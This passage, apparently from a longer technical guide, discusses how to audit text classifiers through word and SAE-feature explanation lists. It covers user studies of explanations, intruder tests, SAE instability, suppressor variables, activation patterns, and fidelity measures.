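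For BERT, the 40-word list was the only explanation with a clear effect on test reviews. The group that had seen it lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the control group, and flipped 31.6 per cent of the labels, compared with 12.4 per cent. LIME and integrated gradients had no clear effect, although both describe BERT itself and the list describes only its student model. The group with the list also saw the student model's highlights, so the experiment does not show how well the list would have worked alone.

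People also followed highlights that helped them little. Participants who saw LIME's highlights made 67.2 per cent of their first word substitutions among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, a higher share than with any other method. But editing the words LIME highlighted reduced BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student.

Editing is easier than predicting because it takes less knowledge. Someone who remembers that one word counts towards "fake" can delete it without knowing the weights of the other hundred words in the review. To predict the label, they would have to judge how all the words add up. About one in five edits by the group with the list used a word from it, which was evidently enough to change the score.

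An auditor does not need to predict every label, but does need to judge whether the classifier as a whole learned the right concept, and knowing a few effective words is not enough for that. The hotel reviews are also an unusual case, because people can tell fake ones from genuine ones only about 60 per cent of the time. Arora and colleagues chose them partly so that participants would have few expectations about the answer. People auditing a spam filter or a toxicity classifier have many expectations, which could help them notice an odd entry in the list or lead them to explain it away.

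### Catching a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested the expectation that a shorter list is easier to use, using linear models of apartment prices in New York. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first three, participants saw a model with either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the weights either shown or hidden. The models gave the same prices for nearly all apartments, so only the presentation differed.

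People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its prices, and those who could see all eight weights were the worst. In the first experiment, the largest difference between groups in average error was $129,000, for apartments that cost $1.2 million on average. Most of the word lists described so far have more than eight entries, though a reviewer can often see the theme of a list without calculating anything.

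More surprisingly, people in the first two experiments who could see the models' weights corrected one large pricing error less than people who could not. The error was for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights put the apartment at $1.48 million on average, even though those weights showed the cause of the error.

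In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. The fourth experiment added a warning for some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the warning corrected the model's price more, and did so equally well with or without the weights. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the weights again did worse than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra information distracted people from the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, participants had also just guessed what price the model would predict, and that guess may have influenced their own estimate.

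The third experiment suggests an easy precaution. Before reviewers see a list, they can write down the words they expect on it and the faults they would look for. The experiment tested whether people catch a wrong price, so its result may not carry over to judging a list of words.

Explanations can also make people trust a classifier's label more without helping them judge whether it is right. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones in the same dataset, with different kinds of help from a linear classifier that was right 87 per cent of the time. Highlighting the ten most heavily weighted words, without showing which label they supported, improved people's accuracy only slightly. Showing the classifier's label improved it by about 21 per cent relative to no help,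 and adding a statement that the classifier was accurate raised the improvement to about 46 per cent. Adding highlights to the label had much the same effect as adding that statement.

People may also prefer an explanation that does not describe the classifier at all. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They instructed a language model to judge reviews by the cues these people mentioned, such as excessive detail or a promotional tone, and to explain its verdict. One reason it gave for its verdict on a review was that the writer called the product both a daughter's Christmas present and a son's birthday present. In a survey of 166 people, such reasons got higher ratings for understandability, satisfaction and trust than highlights from a trained classifier.

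The written reasons may well be more useful to shoppers, but the instructions did not require them to reflect the trained classifier's weights. They could therefore be convincing even if the classifier used none of the cues. The same objection applies to any audit that asks reviewers only whether a list seems clear or fitting, as Jia and colleagues did with their newspaper lists.

### Finding the odd word out

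A rating depends on what each reader means by a good list. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) replaced ratings with a task that has a right answer. They used topic models, which work without labels and sort the words of a text collection into groups, called topics, that tend to occur together. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight online workers then looked for the word that did not belong.

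Most people see at once that "apple" is the intruder in the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". When a topic's five words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six. The share of people who find it therefore measures the topic's coherence, which *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes as the sense that a set of words belongs to a recognisable category.

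One topic from the *New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's five most probable words. The topic therefore failed the test of coherence, but the workers were wrong to reject "taxis" as part of what the model had learned.

Auditors need to distinguish a list's coherence from its accuracy. "Posting" and "Host" would look like intruders among words about atheism, but the newsgroup classifier relied on them, so deleting them would make the list more coherent but less accurate. An auditor can instead treat real entries that readers mistake for intruders in the test as possible spurious features.

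This would not find every spurious feature, because some are coherent. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on the names of prolific posters, and those names would have formed an obvious category. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their texts, because early participants needed too much general knowledge to recognise them. Removing proper nouns in the newsgroup example would have hidden much of the fault.

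More accurate models do not necessarily have more coherent topics. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, and the one that usually predicted unseen texts best had the least coherent topics. Judgments of coherence also depend on the reader, since a list for a legal or medical classifier may seem incoherent only to people outside the field. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), researchers have rarely, if ever, tried the test on specialist texts.

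The same test works for SAE features before anyone has named them. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a reader five snippets of 32 tokens each, four that activated the feature and one, the intruder, that did not. They marked a few random tokens in the intruder so that it looked like the rest. On 56 features from a small language model, human readers found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The rate was above 80 per cent for a third of the features and below 30 per cent for one in seven.

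The readers were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so people with less experience of SAEs might do worse. Accuracy averaged 78 per cent for the snippets that activated the feature most strongly and fell for weaker activations. A name based on the strongest examples may therefore be a poor description of the feature in the many texts where it is only weakly active but still adds to the score.

Developers can train a classifier to make its concepts more coherent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, have a language model summarise each of a classifier's concepts and then mark where it appears in new texts. They then train the classifier further to bring its concepts closer to those marks and to suppress concepts that the language model labels as meaningless. This should make the list easier to read, but the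 classifier may still have the wrong concepts.

### Applying a definition consistently

A reviewer who reads a feature's name also needs to know which texts have the feature. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, made this a condition for using a feature at all. They measure it with Cohen's kappa, or κ, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

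κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the feature at random, but as often as they actually did. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Suppose that two people each find a feature in 10 of 100 texts and agree on 90 of the texts. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of them, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite the 90 per cent agreement, both people found the feature in only five of the 15 texts where at least one of them did.

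In Wang and colleagues' method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, a language model compares similar texts that have opposite labels and proposes features that might explain the difference. Some features concern wording, such as whether a text contains a final game score, and come with an exact search pattern. Others concern meaning, such as whether a text cites a law without telling a personal story, and come with step-by-step reading instructions. Two other language models then apply each definition separately. The method rejects a feature if the agreement between them (κ) is below 0.70, or if the feature adds nothing to the predictions from the features already accepted.

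On ten classification tasks, the method predicted about as well as the Text Bottleneck Model, in which a single language model both proposes the features and applies them. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two classes) was 0.71. A sparse probe on unnamed coordinates reached 0.79, so using readable features lowered accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then had 194 people apply the definitions for two of the tasks, recognising sarcasm and science and technology news. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. The average κ between people was 0.69 for sarcasm and 0.68 for news with the new method's features, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 with the older method's. Two reviewers reading the older method's names would often have had different sets of texts in mind.

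The features about meaning have a weakness that the averages don't show. Features with a search pattern pass the screen automatically, because two models that run the same pattern always agree. On the news task, five features with reading instructions had enough human ratings for a comparison, and their average κ was 0.75 between language models but 0.39 between people. The models may share ways of interpreting text that people do not, so their agreement is a poor substitute for a test with human readers.

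Another group of 38 people rated whether each feature merely restated the label. The older method described a classifier of sports news with the feature "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a correlation of 0.94 with the label. Readers would find this entry clear, coherent and relevant, but would learn almost nothing about how the classifier recognises sports news. The classifier could be using match scores, players' names or the style of a particular news agency. For sarcasm, four of the older method's six features, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", received the worst possible rating. The new method's features had better average ratings on all ten tasks.

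Agreement on a definition shows only that people understand a feature's name the same way. They could agree perfectly about which peer reviews have a colon after each heading, even though that feature is spurious.

### Exploring without a set question

Auditors are more likely to browse than to start with a single definition or a set of six words. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool for exploring the features of a text classifier, and watched five doctoral students browse with it. All five researched how to interpret machine-learning models and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each had 30 minutes to investigate the news-topic classifier.

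SAEfarer ranks features by what the classifier does with the texts that activate them. For example, a user can ask for the features most often active in science articles that the classifier mistook for business news. For each feature, the tool shows short snippets around the tokens where the feature is most active, and charts of the classifier's predictions and errors.

The students often asked to see the whole article. Some had found features linked to many errors that seemed reasonable judging from the snippets. Without the full text, they could not tell whether the classifier or the person who had labelled the article was wrong. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box did not always reproduce the feature's activity, because the rest of the article had affected it.

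Most of them also asked for a view of all the features active in one text, and some wanted to find groups of features that tend to be active together. A list with one feature per line makes such groups hard to see, as with the three entries for "potential" and "potentially" in the peer-review detector.

Some students doubted the quality of the SAE itself because they could not interpret certain features or predict when those features would be active. Kerrigan and colleagues show how the choice of examples can add to this problem. One feature responded to nuclear weapons in its strongest examples, but to troops, threats and international conflict in general in weaker ones.

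The students gave the tool a usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as good. But Kerrigan and colleagues did not plant a fault in the classifier or score the students' conclusions. The pilot therefore shows what informed reviewers ask for, but not whether they would have found a spurious feature. The rankings could also have misled the students, because a feature can be common in misclassified texts without causing the errors.

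### A test that an auditor can run

Auditors most need to know whether readers can tell from a list if a classifier learned the intended concept or a spurious one. They can measure this with classifiers for which the answer is known. In the newsgroup example, they could train one classifier on complete messages and another on messages without headers, names or addresses. They could then swap headers between test messages and check that the first classifier's labels change accordingly, which would confirm that it relies on headers. Finally, they would make a list from each classifier by the same method.

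Each reader sees one list and chooses what the classifier mainly responds to:

- the religious views in the message
- who sent the message and from where
- how angry the writer sounds
- whether the message asks a question

The second option is the suspected spurious feature, which is the right answer for the faulty classifier. The other two wrong answers should be plausible enough that a reader cannot easily rule them out. Chang and colleagues used a similar format in a second task, in which people saw the start of an article and four word lists, and picked the list that did not belong to the article.

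With four options, a reader who guesses is right a quarter of the time. The probability that exactly k of 20 guessing readers are right is

C(20, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers out of 20. Adding this up from k = 10 to k = 20 gives about 0.014. If ten or more of 20 readers choose correctly, guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes 20 separate readers. Twenty answers from one person would not be independent, because that person might notice a pattern or repeat the same mistake.

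A lower score does not prove that the list is useless. If each reader had a 50 per cent chance of finding the right answer, twice the rate of guessing, the chance that ten or more of the 20 found it would be only 59 per cent. At 60 per cent per reader, that chance rises to 87 per cent. Detecting smaller effects requires more readers.

People who guess do not choose evenly. Someone who knows that the classifier separates atheists from Christians may pick "religious views" whatever is on the list, while someone who suspects a trick may pick the sender. The auditor can check for this by giving other readers a decoy list of random words that come from the same messages and are about as common as the real entries. Suppose 14 of 20 readers choose the sender for the faulty classifier's list and 5 of 20 do so for the decoy. If the list made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction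 would occur about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the numbers were 14 and 12, most readers would probably have chosen the sender without seeing the real list.

The classifier trained without headers provides another control. Readers who also choose the sender when shown this classifier's list are raising false alarms. The auditor should therefore report both how many readers miss the fault and how many see one that isn't there.

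In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people chose which of five candidate concepts matched a highlighted part of an image. They could pick up to three or decline to answer. An auditor could likewise offer an "I can't tell" option to separate readers who are unsure from those who are confidently wrong. If the auditor counts it as a wrong answer, guessing readers still have at most a 1.4 per cent chance of reaching ten. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a feature's description and decided which of two similar texts activated the feature, for 50 features each. An auditor could similarly test whether readers can apply the concept they chose by showing them two copies of a message with different headers and asking which one the classifier is more likely to label as atheist.

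A good result would probably overstate how well readers do in a real audit, where they aren't given the right answer as one of four options. Auditors can partly allow for this by asking readers to describe the classifier in their own words before they see the options. Picking the right concept is also easier than deciding which entries to disable.

None of these studies measured whether readers notice what a list omits, which is their largest gap. Arora and colleagues' 40 words left out most of the student's vocabulary, but participants did not have to say what might be missing. The intruder test only adds a word that does not belong, so it does not measure whether readers notice a missing one. Wang and colleagues' raters judged features one definition at a time.

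An auditor could test for omissions by deleting the header words, names and addresses from the faulty classifier's list and showing the rest to new readers. The remaining words would mostly concern religion, so many readers would presumably choose "religious views", even though the classifier still relied on the headers. If they chose it as often as readers of the sound classifier's list, readers could not detect the fault from the list alone. Such omissions can mislead experts too. Printing the list's fidelity beside it would at least warn readers that something was missing. The auditor could show that figure to half of the readers to see whether it changes their answers.

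## Why a list can look right while other features decide

The test just described hides the decisive features on purpose by deleting the header words from a list. An auditor who follows a standard method correctly can also end up with a list that hides them, and the remaining entries may still look like a sensible description of the concept. Inaccurate feature names, discussed earlier, are one cause, but the others can mislead even when every name is correct.

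### Many small weights

Suppose a classifier of customer complaints gives a weight of 1 to each of ten words, such as "refund" and "broken", and each word occurs in 2 per cent of texts. Another 2,000 words each have a weight of only 0.05 but occur in 10 per cent of texts. An auditor who sorts the words by weight will list the first ten, which all fit the concept of a complaint.

To see how much the list matters, we can compare how much each group of words makes the score vary from text to text. If words occur independently and only their presence counts, a word with weight w that occurs in a share p of texts adds w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the score:

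Listed words: 10 × 1² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.196

Unlisted words: 2,000 × 0.05² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

The ten listed words account for 0.196 out of 0.646, or about 30 per cent. About 82 per cent of texts contain none of them, so the unlisted words produce all the differences between those texts' scores.

Words in real texts do not occur independently. A formal text contains many formal words, so their small contributions add up instead of averaging out. If every pair of the 2,000 unlisted words had a correlation of just 0.001, their combined variance would triple to 1.35, and the list's share would fall to 13 per cent.

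Classifiers built on SAE features can also have a dense tail of small weights. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes for 113 classification tasks, using either a language model's activations or its SAE features. For the SAE probes, they kept only the k features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. Larger values of k gave better probes, so features far down the ranking still helped. They used 16 features for probes meant to be easy to interpret and 128 for probes meant to perform well.

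An auditor can detect a dense tail by measuring the list's fidelity, because the listed features alone will reproduce little of the score's variance. Adding entries will barely increase that share. In the complaints example with independent words, doubling the list to 20 words would raise it by only about a third of a percentage point.

### Correlated features

An L1 penalty removes most of the tail by setting weights to zero, but when features occur together, which of them it keeps is arbitrary. Suppose that "kind" and "regards" always occur in the same emails, the same number of times in each. Any given email then gets the same score whether the weights are (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). The L1 penalty is also the same, 2λ, so training does not favor any of the three. With a penalty on squared weights, the penalties would be 4λ, 4λ and 2λ, so training would give the two words equal weights.

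Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that this difference between the penalties holds for identical features in general. When features are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to keep one from the group, and it may not be the one an auditor would care about. With two features, the gap between their weights depends on how closely the labels follow the difference between the features. If the two are nearly identical, they differ in only a few texts, so a slightly different sample can change which one the lasso keeps.

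This is harmless if the two words mean the same thing, as with "beijing" and "in beijing" in the newspaper lists. But if a prolific poster called Keith writes about "morality" in nearly every message and few other people use the word, a lasso classifier might keep "morality" and drop "keith", and the list would look fine. The list is also correct if this is the classifier in use, but if it only imitates another classifier, the original may be using "keith". The two classifiers would disagree only on the few messages in which one word occurs without the other.

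To find pairs of words that substitute for each other, an auditor can draw many random halves of the training texts and make a list from each. Two words are probably substitutes if each appears on about half of the lists but they rarely appear on the same one.

Zou and Hastie's own solution is the elastic net, which uses both kinds of penalty:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ and weights of the same sign, the gap between their weights before the final rescaling step is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times the sum of the labels' absolute values. With λ₂ = 1, this multiplier is 0.2 for a correlation of 0.98 and zero for identical features. Correlated words therefore tend to enter the list together. This makes the list longer and more repetitive, but a reviewer would see "keith" as well as "morality".

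### Dictionaries that change between training runs

A list of SAE features also depends on which SAE the auditor uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting values. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

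Some of the features found in only one SAE had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor using the second SAE might never have seen an entry about court citations, even if the classifier relied on them.

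In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 96 SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features mostly responded to surface forms such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for the stable features.

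Auditors often look for this kind of feature, such as the colons after headings in the AI-written peer reviews. Gerasimov and colleagues found that disabling unstable features did much less damage to the SAE's reconstructions and the model's next-token predictions than disabling a quarter as many stable features. But the experiment did not include classifiers, and a classifier can give a large weight to a property that hardly affects the next token.

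The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. The SAEs seem to have divided the same region of activation space along different axes. The part of a classifier's direction in this region stays the same, but it might translate into two comma features with one SAE and five line-ending features with another. An auditor who repeats the translation with a second SAE can check whether the two lists agree on groups of related features, even if the individual entries differ.

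Researchers can also make the dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from features that had appeared in many runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best combination of features for each activation. For four small vision and language models, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was 0.84, about 18 per cent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE. The search takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

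Consistency across runs is a useful indication that the features are right, but not a guarantee, since every run could make the same mistake. On artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how well dictionaries from different runs agreed and how well they recovered the true features.

### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can have a large weight even though it has no connection to the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain how this happens in classifiers of brain recordings, and the same mathematics applies to text. Suppose that the number of negative words in a customer's email, x₁, depends on how dissatisfied the customer is, s, and on how wordy the customer is, d. The number of filler words, x₂, depends only on wordiness:

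x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The classifier uses x₂ only to remove the effect of wordiness from x₁. If wordiness and dissatisfaction are unrelated, satisfied and dissatisfied customers use filler words equally often, but a reviewer who saw these weights would probably conclude that filler words indicate satisfaction.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

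A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first feature, while the second feature averages zero in both. Within each class, the features have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, and the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

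A significance test would not expose the suppressor, because the classifier relies on it and will give it a similar weight each time it is trained. For the same reason, an L1 penalty can leave it on the list. Transforming the features to remove their correlations may not help either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested one such transformation, sphering, on a two-feature example, and the best classifier still gave weight to the suppressor.

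### Replacing weights with patterns

To correct for suppressors, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the classifier's score across texts. Leaving out the constant b, the score is ŝ = w·x, and the new value for feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

For all the features together, this is the vector a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ), where Σₓ is the features' covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues call this vector the activation pattern. In the email example, the score equals s, which varies with negative words but not with filler words, so the pattern is (1, 0).

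The example with weights (1, 2) takes a little more calculation. If the classes are equally large, the difference between their averages raises the overall variance of the first feature to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. Leaving out the division by Var(ŝ), which affects both features equally, the pattern is

a₁ = (3.27 × 1) + (−0.30 × 2) = 2.67

a₂ = (−0.30 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) = 0

The correction gives the suppressor a value of zero, even though it had twice the weight of the other feature.

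Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 samples of 64 features. The corrected patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal. The weights had correlations of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. The patterns also varied less between datasets than the weights did.

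To calculate the pattern, an auditor needs only a sample of texts with their feature values and scores. For a probe, Σₓw is a direction in activation space, just as w is, so the auditor can translate it into tokens or SAE features in the same way.

However, the pattern shows which features vary with the score, not which features produce it. In the email example, adding filler words to a complaint lowers its score, even though filler words are unrelated to dissatisfaction. An auditor who wants to know whether customers or staff could manipulate the classifier needs the filler words' weight of −1, not their pattern value of 0. Conversely, if a classifier uses "morality" and ignores "keith", both words will have high pattern values because they occur together.

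Comparing each feature's weight with its pattern value is therefore more informative than choosing one. A large weight with a pattern value near zero suggests a suppressor, and a zero weight with a large pattern value suggests a correlated feature that the classifier does not use. Changing a feature and watching the score will not identify a suppressor, since the score does depend on it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples, also assigns importance to suppressors.

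The pattern can also reveal little about the classifier itself. For a classifier trained by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label in the training data, which an auditor could calculate without any classifier. The proportionality is no longer exact if training uses a penalty or a different measure of misfit. If the classifier predicts badly, noise in its scores also affects the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues recommend considering the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

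*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the correction to brain recordings and interprets only the size of the pattern values, because their signs can depend on the class labels, the penalty and correlations between sources. An auditor who did the same with text would be unable to tell words that count for a label from words that count against it.

The formula applies only to linear classifiers, but suppressors also affect explanations of nonlinear ones, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out. Haufe and colleagues suggest using regression to predict the features from the score when no formula is available. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extends the idea of patterns to deep networks.

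### Properties that no word expresses

Some properties affect the score without appearing on the list. For example, the length of a text is the sum of its word counts. If every word's weight rose by 0.01, a text of 500 words would gain 4 points over a text of 100 words. The order of the words by weight would not change, so a list of the top words would look the same.

Word overlap is a different problem, because no set of word weights can represent it. A classifier that judges whether an answer agrees with a passage might count the words the two share. The word "river" would then raise the score only if it occurred in both. A word-count student trained to imitate this classifier could pick up words that happen to be common in matching pairs, but it would not learn to check whether a word occurs in both texts.

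Kantamneni and colleagues found that punctuation could separate texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.82, so given one random text of each kind, it would rank them correctly 82 per cent of the time. But the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The probes used only the activation at the last token, so the researchers checked how the texts ended. AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts in a space. This difference probably comes more from how the dataset was prepared than from how people and ChatGPT write.

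Finding the same problem did not require an SAE. An ordinary logistic-regression probe run over 2.8 million tokens of general text also gave its highest scores to punctuation. An auditor might have dismissed this result, since punctuation can also score highly because of the words before it. Counting the last characters of the texts in each class showed that punctuation itself was a useful cue.

In that case, the feature's description was a warning. Another feature identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.782, but its description was similarly suspicious: strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. But a description can also seem exactly right. The best feature for recognising the phrase "living room" in a sentence supposedly detected "mentions of living rooms" and had an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French,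 its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one, so it depended on the language as well as the meaning.

The researchers also tried removing features that looked irrelevant, keeping only the one that a language model ranked as most relevant among the eight main features for the task. This raised the AUC on the French sentences by 0.024, much less than translation had lowered it. Most of the problem therefore lay in the feature that seemed relevant.

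An auditor can look for influential features missing from the list by measuring each text's length, punctuation, language and final character, then checking whether any of these predict the part of the score that the listed features don't explain. Comparing texts that differ in only one of these properties gives a clearer answer, because length and formatting often correlate with particular topics or authors.

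### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

The SAE probes usually performed worse than the ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 tasks, and they chose an SAE probe for only 14. Including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Keeping only some of the features may explain part of this result, but an SAE also loses some of the information in the original activation.

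If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, and e = x − x̂ is what it misses, the classifier's score is

w·x + b = w·x̂ + w·e + b

A list of SAE features can describe only w·x̂, the part of the classifier's score that comes from the SAE's reconstruction. Ordinary SAE training penalizes the overall size of the reconstruction error, e, regardless of the classifier's direction, w. Suppose activations vary only in topic, with variance 95, and independently in politeness, with variance 5. An SAE that reconstructs topic perfectly and omits politeness explains 95 per cent of the variance.

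Suppose a classifier gives topic a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 4. Topic adds 1² × 95 = 95 to the variance of the score, and politeness 4² × 5 = 80. The feature list would include only topics, even though politeness accounts for 46 per cent of the variance.

An auditor can calculate w·e for every text because both the activation and its reconstruction are available. Adding the typical size of w·e to the list as "not reconstructed" would show reviewers how much is missing. The auditor could also read the texts with the largest w·e and look for something they have in common.

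Some of the missing information may be recoverable without training a new SAE. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. They kept each dictionary fixed and searched for the feature activities that best reconstructed each activation, instead of using the encoder's estimates. For a standard SAE with about 3,000 features, this raised the explained variance from 66 to 89 per cent. For one with about 12,000 features, which had learned a poor dictionary, the explained variance fell from 27 to 25 per cent. A better search can't recover a property if the dictionary has no suitable features for it.

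### Lists that leave out the decisive feature

Someone may also leave a feature off the list to make the classifier look acceptable. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested how such omissions affect trust in a classifier that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The classifier used race and gender, but not earlier jail terms or failures to appear in court.

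The participants were law students familiar with bail decisions. In a preliminary survey, 47 of them looked through the 37 available features and marked which ones a classifier should or should not use. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear.

In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three explanations, also written as rules. They said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it, and why. The table shows which features each group saw, how often the rules agreed with the classifier on new cases, and how many students trusted the classifier.

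| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Agreement (%) | Trusted the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual classifier | Included | Omitted | 100 | 9.1 |
| First explanation | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3 | 70 |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9 | 10 |
| Third explanation | Omitted | Included | 98.2 | 88 |

All four groups judged the same classifier, and their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the classifier. With only about ten people in each group, the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be due to chance. The difference between these two groups and the two that saw race and gender is much harder to explain by chance.

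The high agreement was possible because other features in the data can stand in for race and gender. At the extreme, if two features always have the same value, rules that use one will agree perfectly with a classifier that uses the other. A list can therefore have high fidelity on ordinary data even when it omits the feature that matters most, just as a list of only insults can miss a toxicity classifier's reliance on words for religious or ethnic groups.

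The participants judged short sets of rules about defendants, so the percentages may not carry over to word lists. But the study shows that such rules can mislead even reviewers who know the domain. These students knew which features would be unacceptable and rejected the classifier when the rules included them. When the rules omitted those features, most students assumed that the classifier did not use them.

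Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the six remaining students explore the classifier interactively. They could ask, for example, how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The group was very small, but the result suggests reviewers should be able to ask about features not on the list.

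## Testing whether the listed features carry the decision

Auditors can test a classifier more systematically than the law students in the bail study did. The easiest test only requires scoring some held-out texts twice, while the most laborious requires hundreds of carefully rewritten texts.

### Scoring texts from the list alone

To measure fidelity, an auditor takes texts that played no part in making the list and scores each one with the full classifier and with the listed features only. Agreement is the share of texts that get the same verdict both times. If s is the full score and ŝ is the score from the list, the share of variance that the list reproduces is

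1 − Var(s − ŝ) / Var(s)

This is 1 if the list reproduces every difference between the texts' scores, and 0 if it does no better than giving every text the average score.

A list for a direction w amounts to an approximate direction ŵ. It omits r·x from the score of a text with features or activations x, where r = w − ŵ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x across texts, the omitted part has variance rᵀΣr and the whole score has variance wᵀΣw.

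An approximation can be very close to w in angle and still miss most of the variance. Suppose that w = (0.99, 0.141), which has a length of 1, and that the list covers only the first coordinate. The cosine similarity between the list's direction and w is 0.99. But if the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 100, the variances of the two parts are

Listed part: 0.99² × 1 = 0.98

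Missing part: 0.141² × 100 = 1.99

The list misses 1.99 out of 2.97, or 67 per cent. If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, the list gives the right verdict for about 69 per cent of texts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

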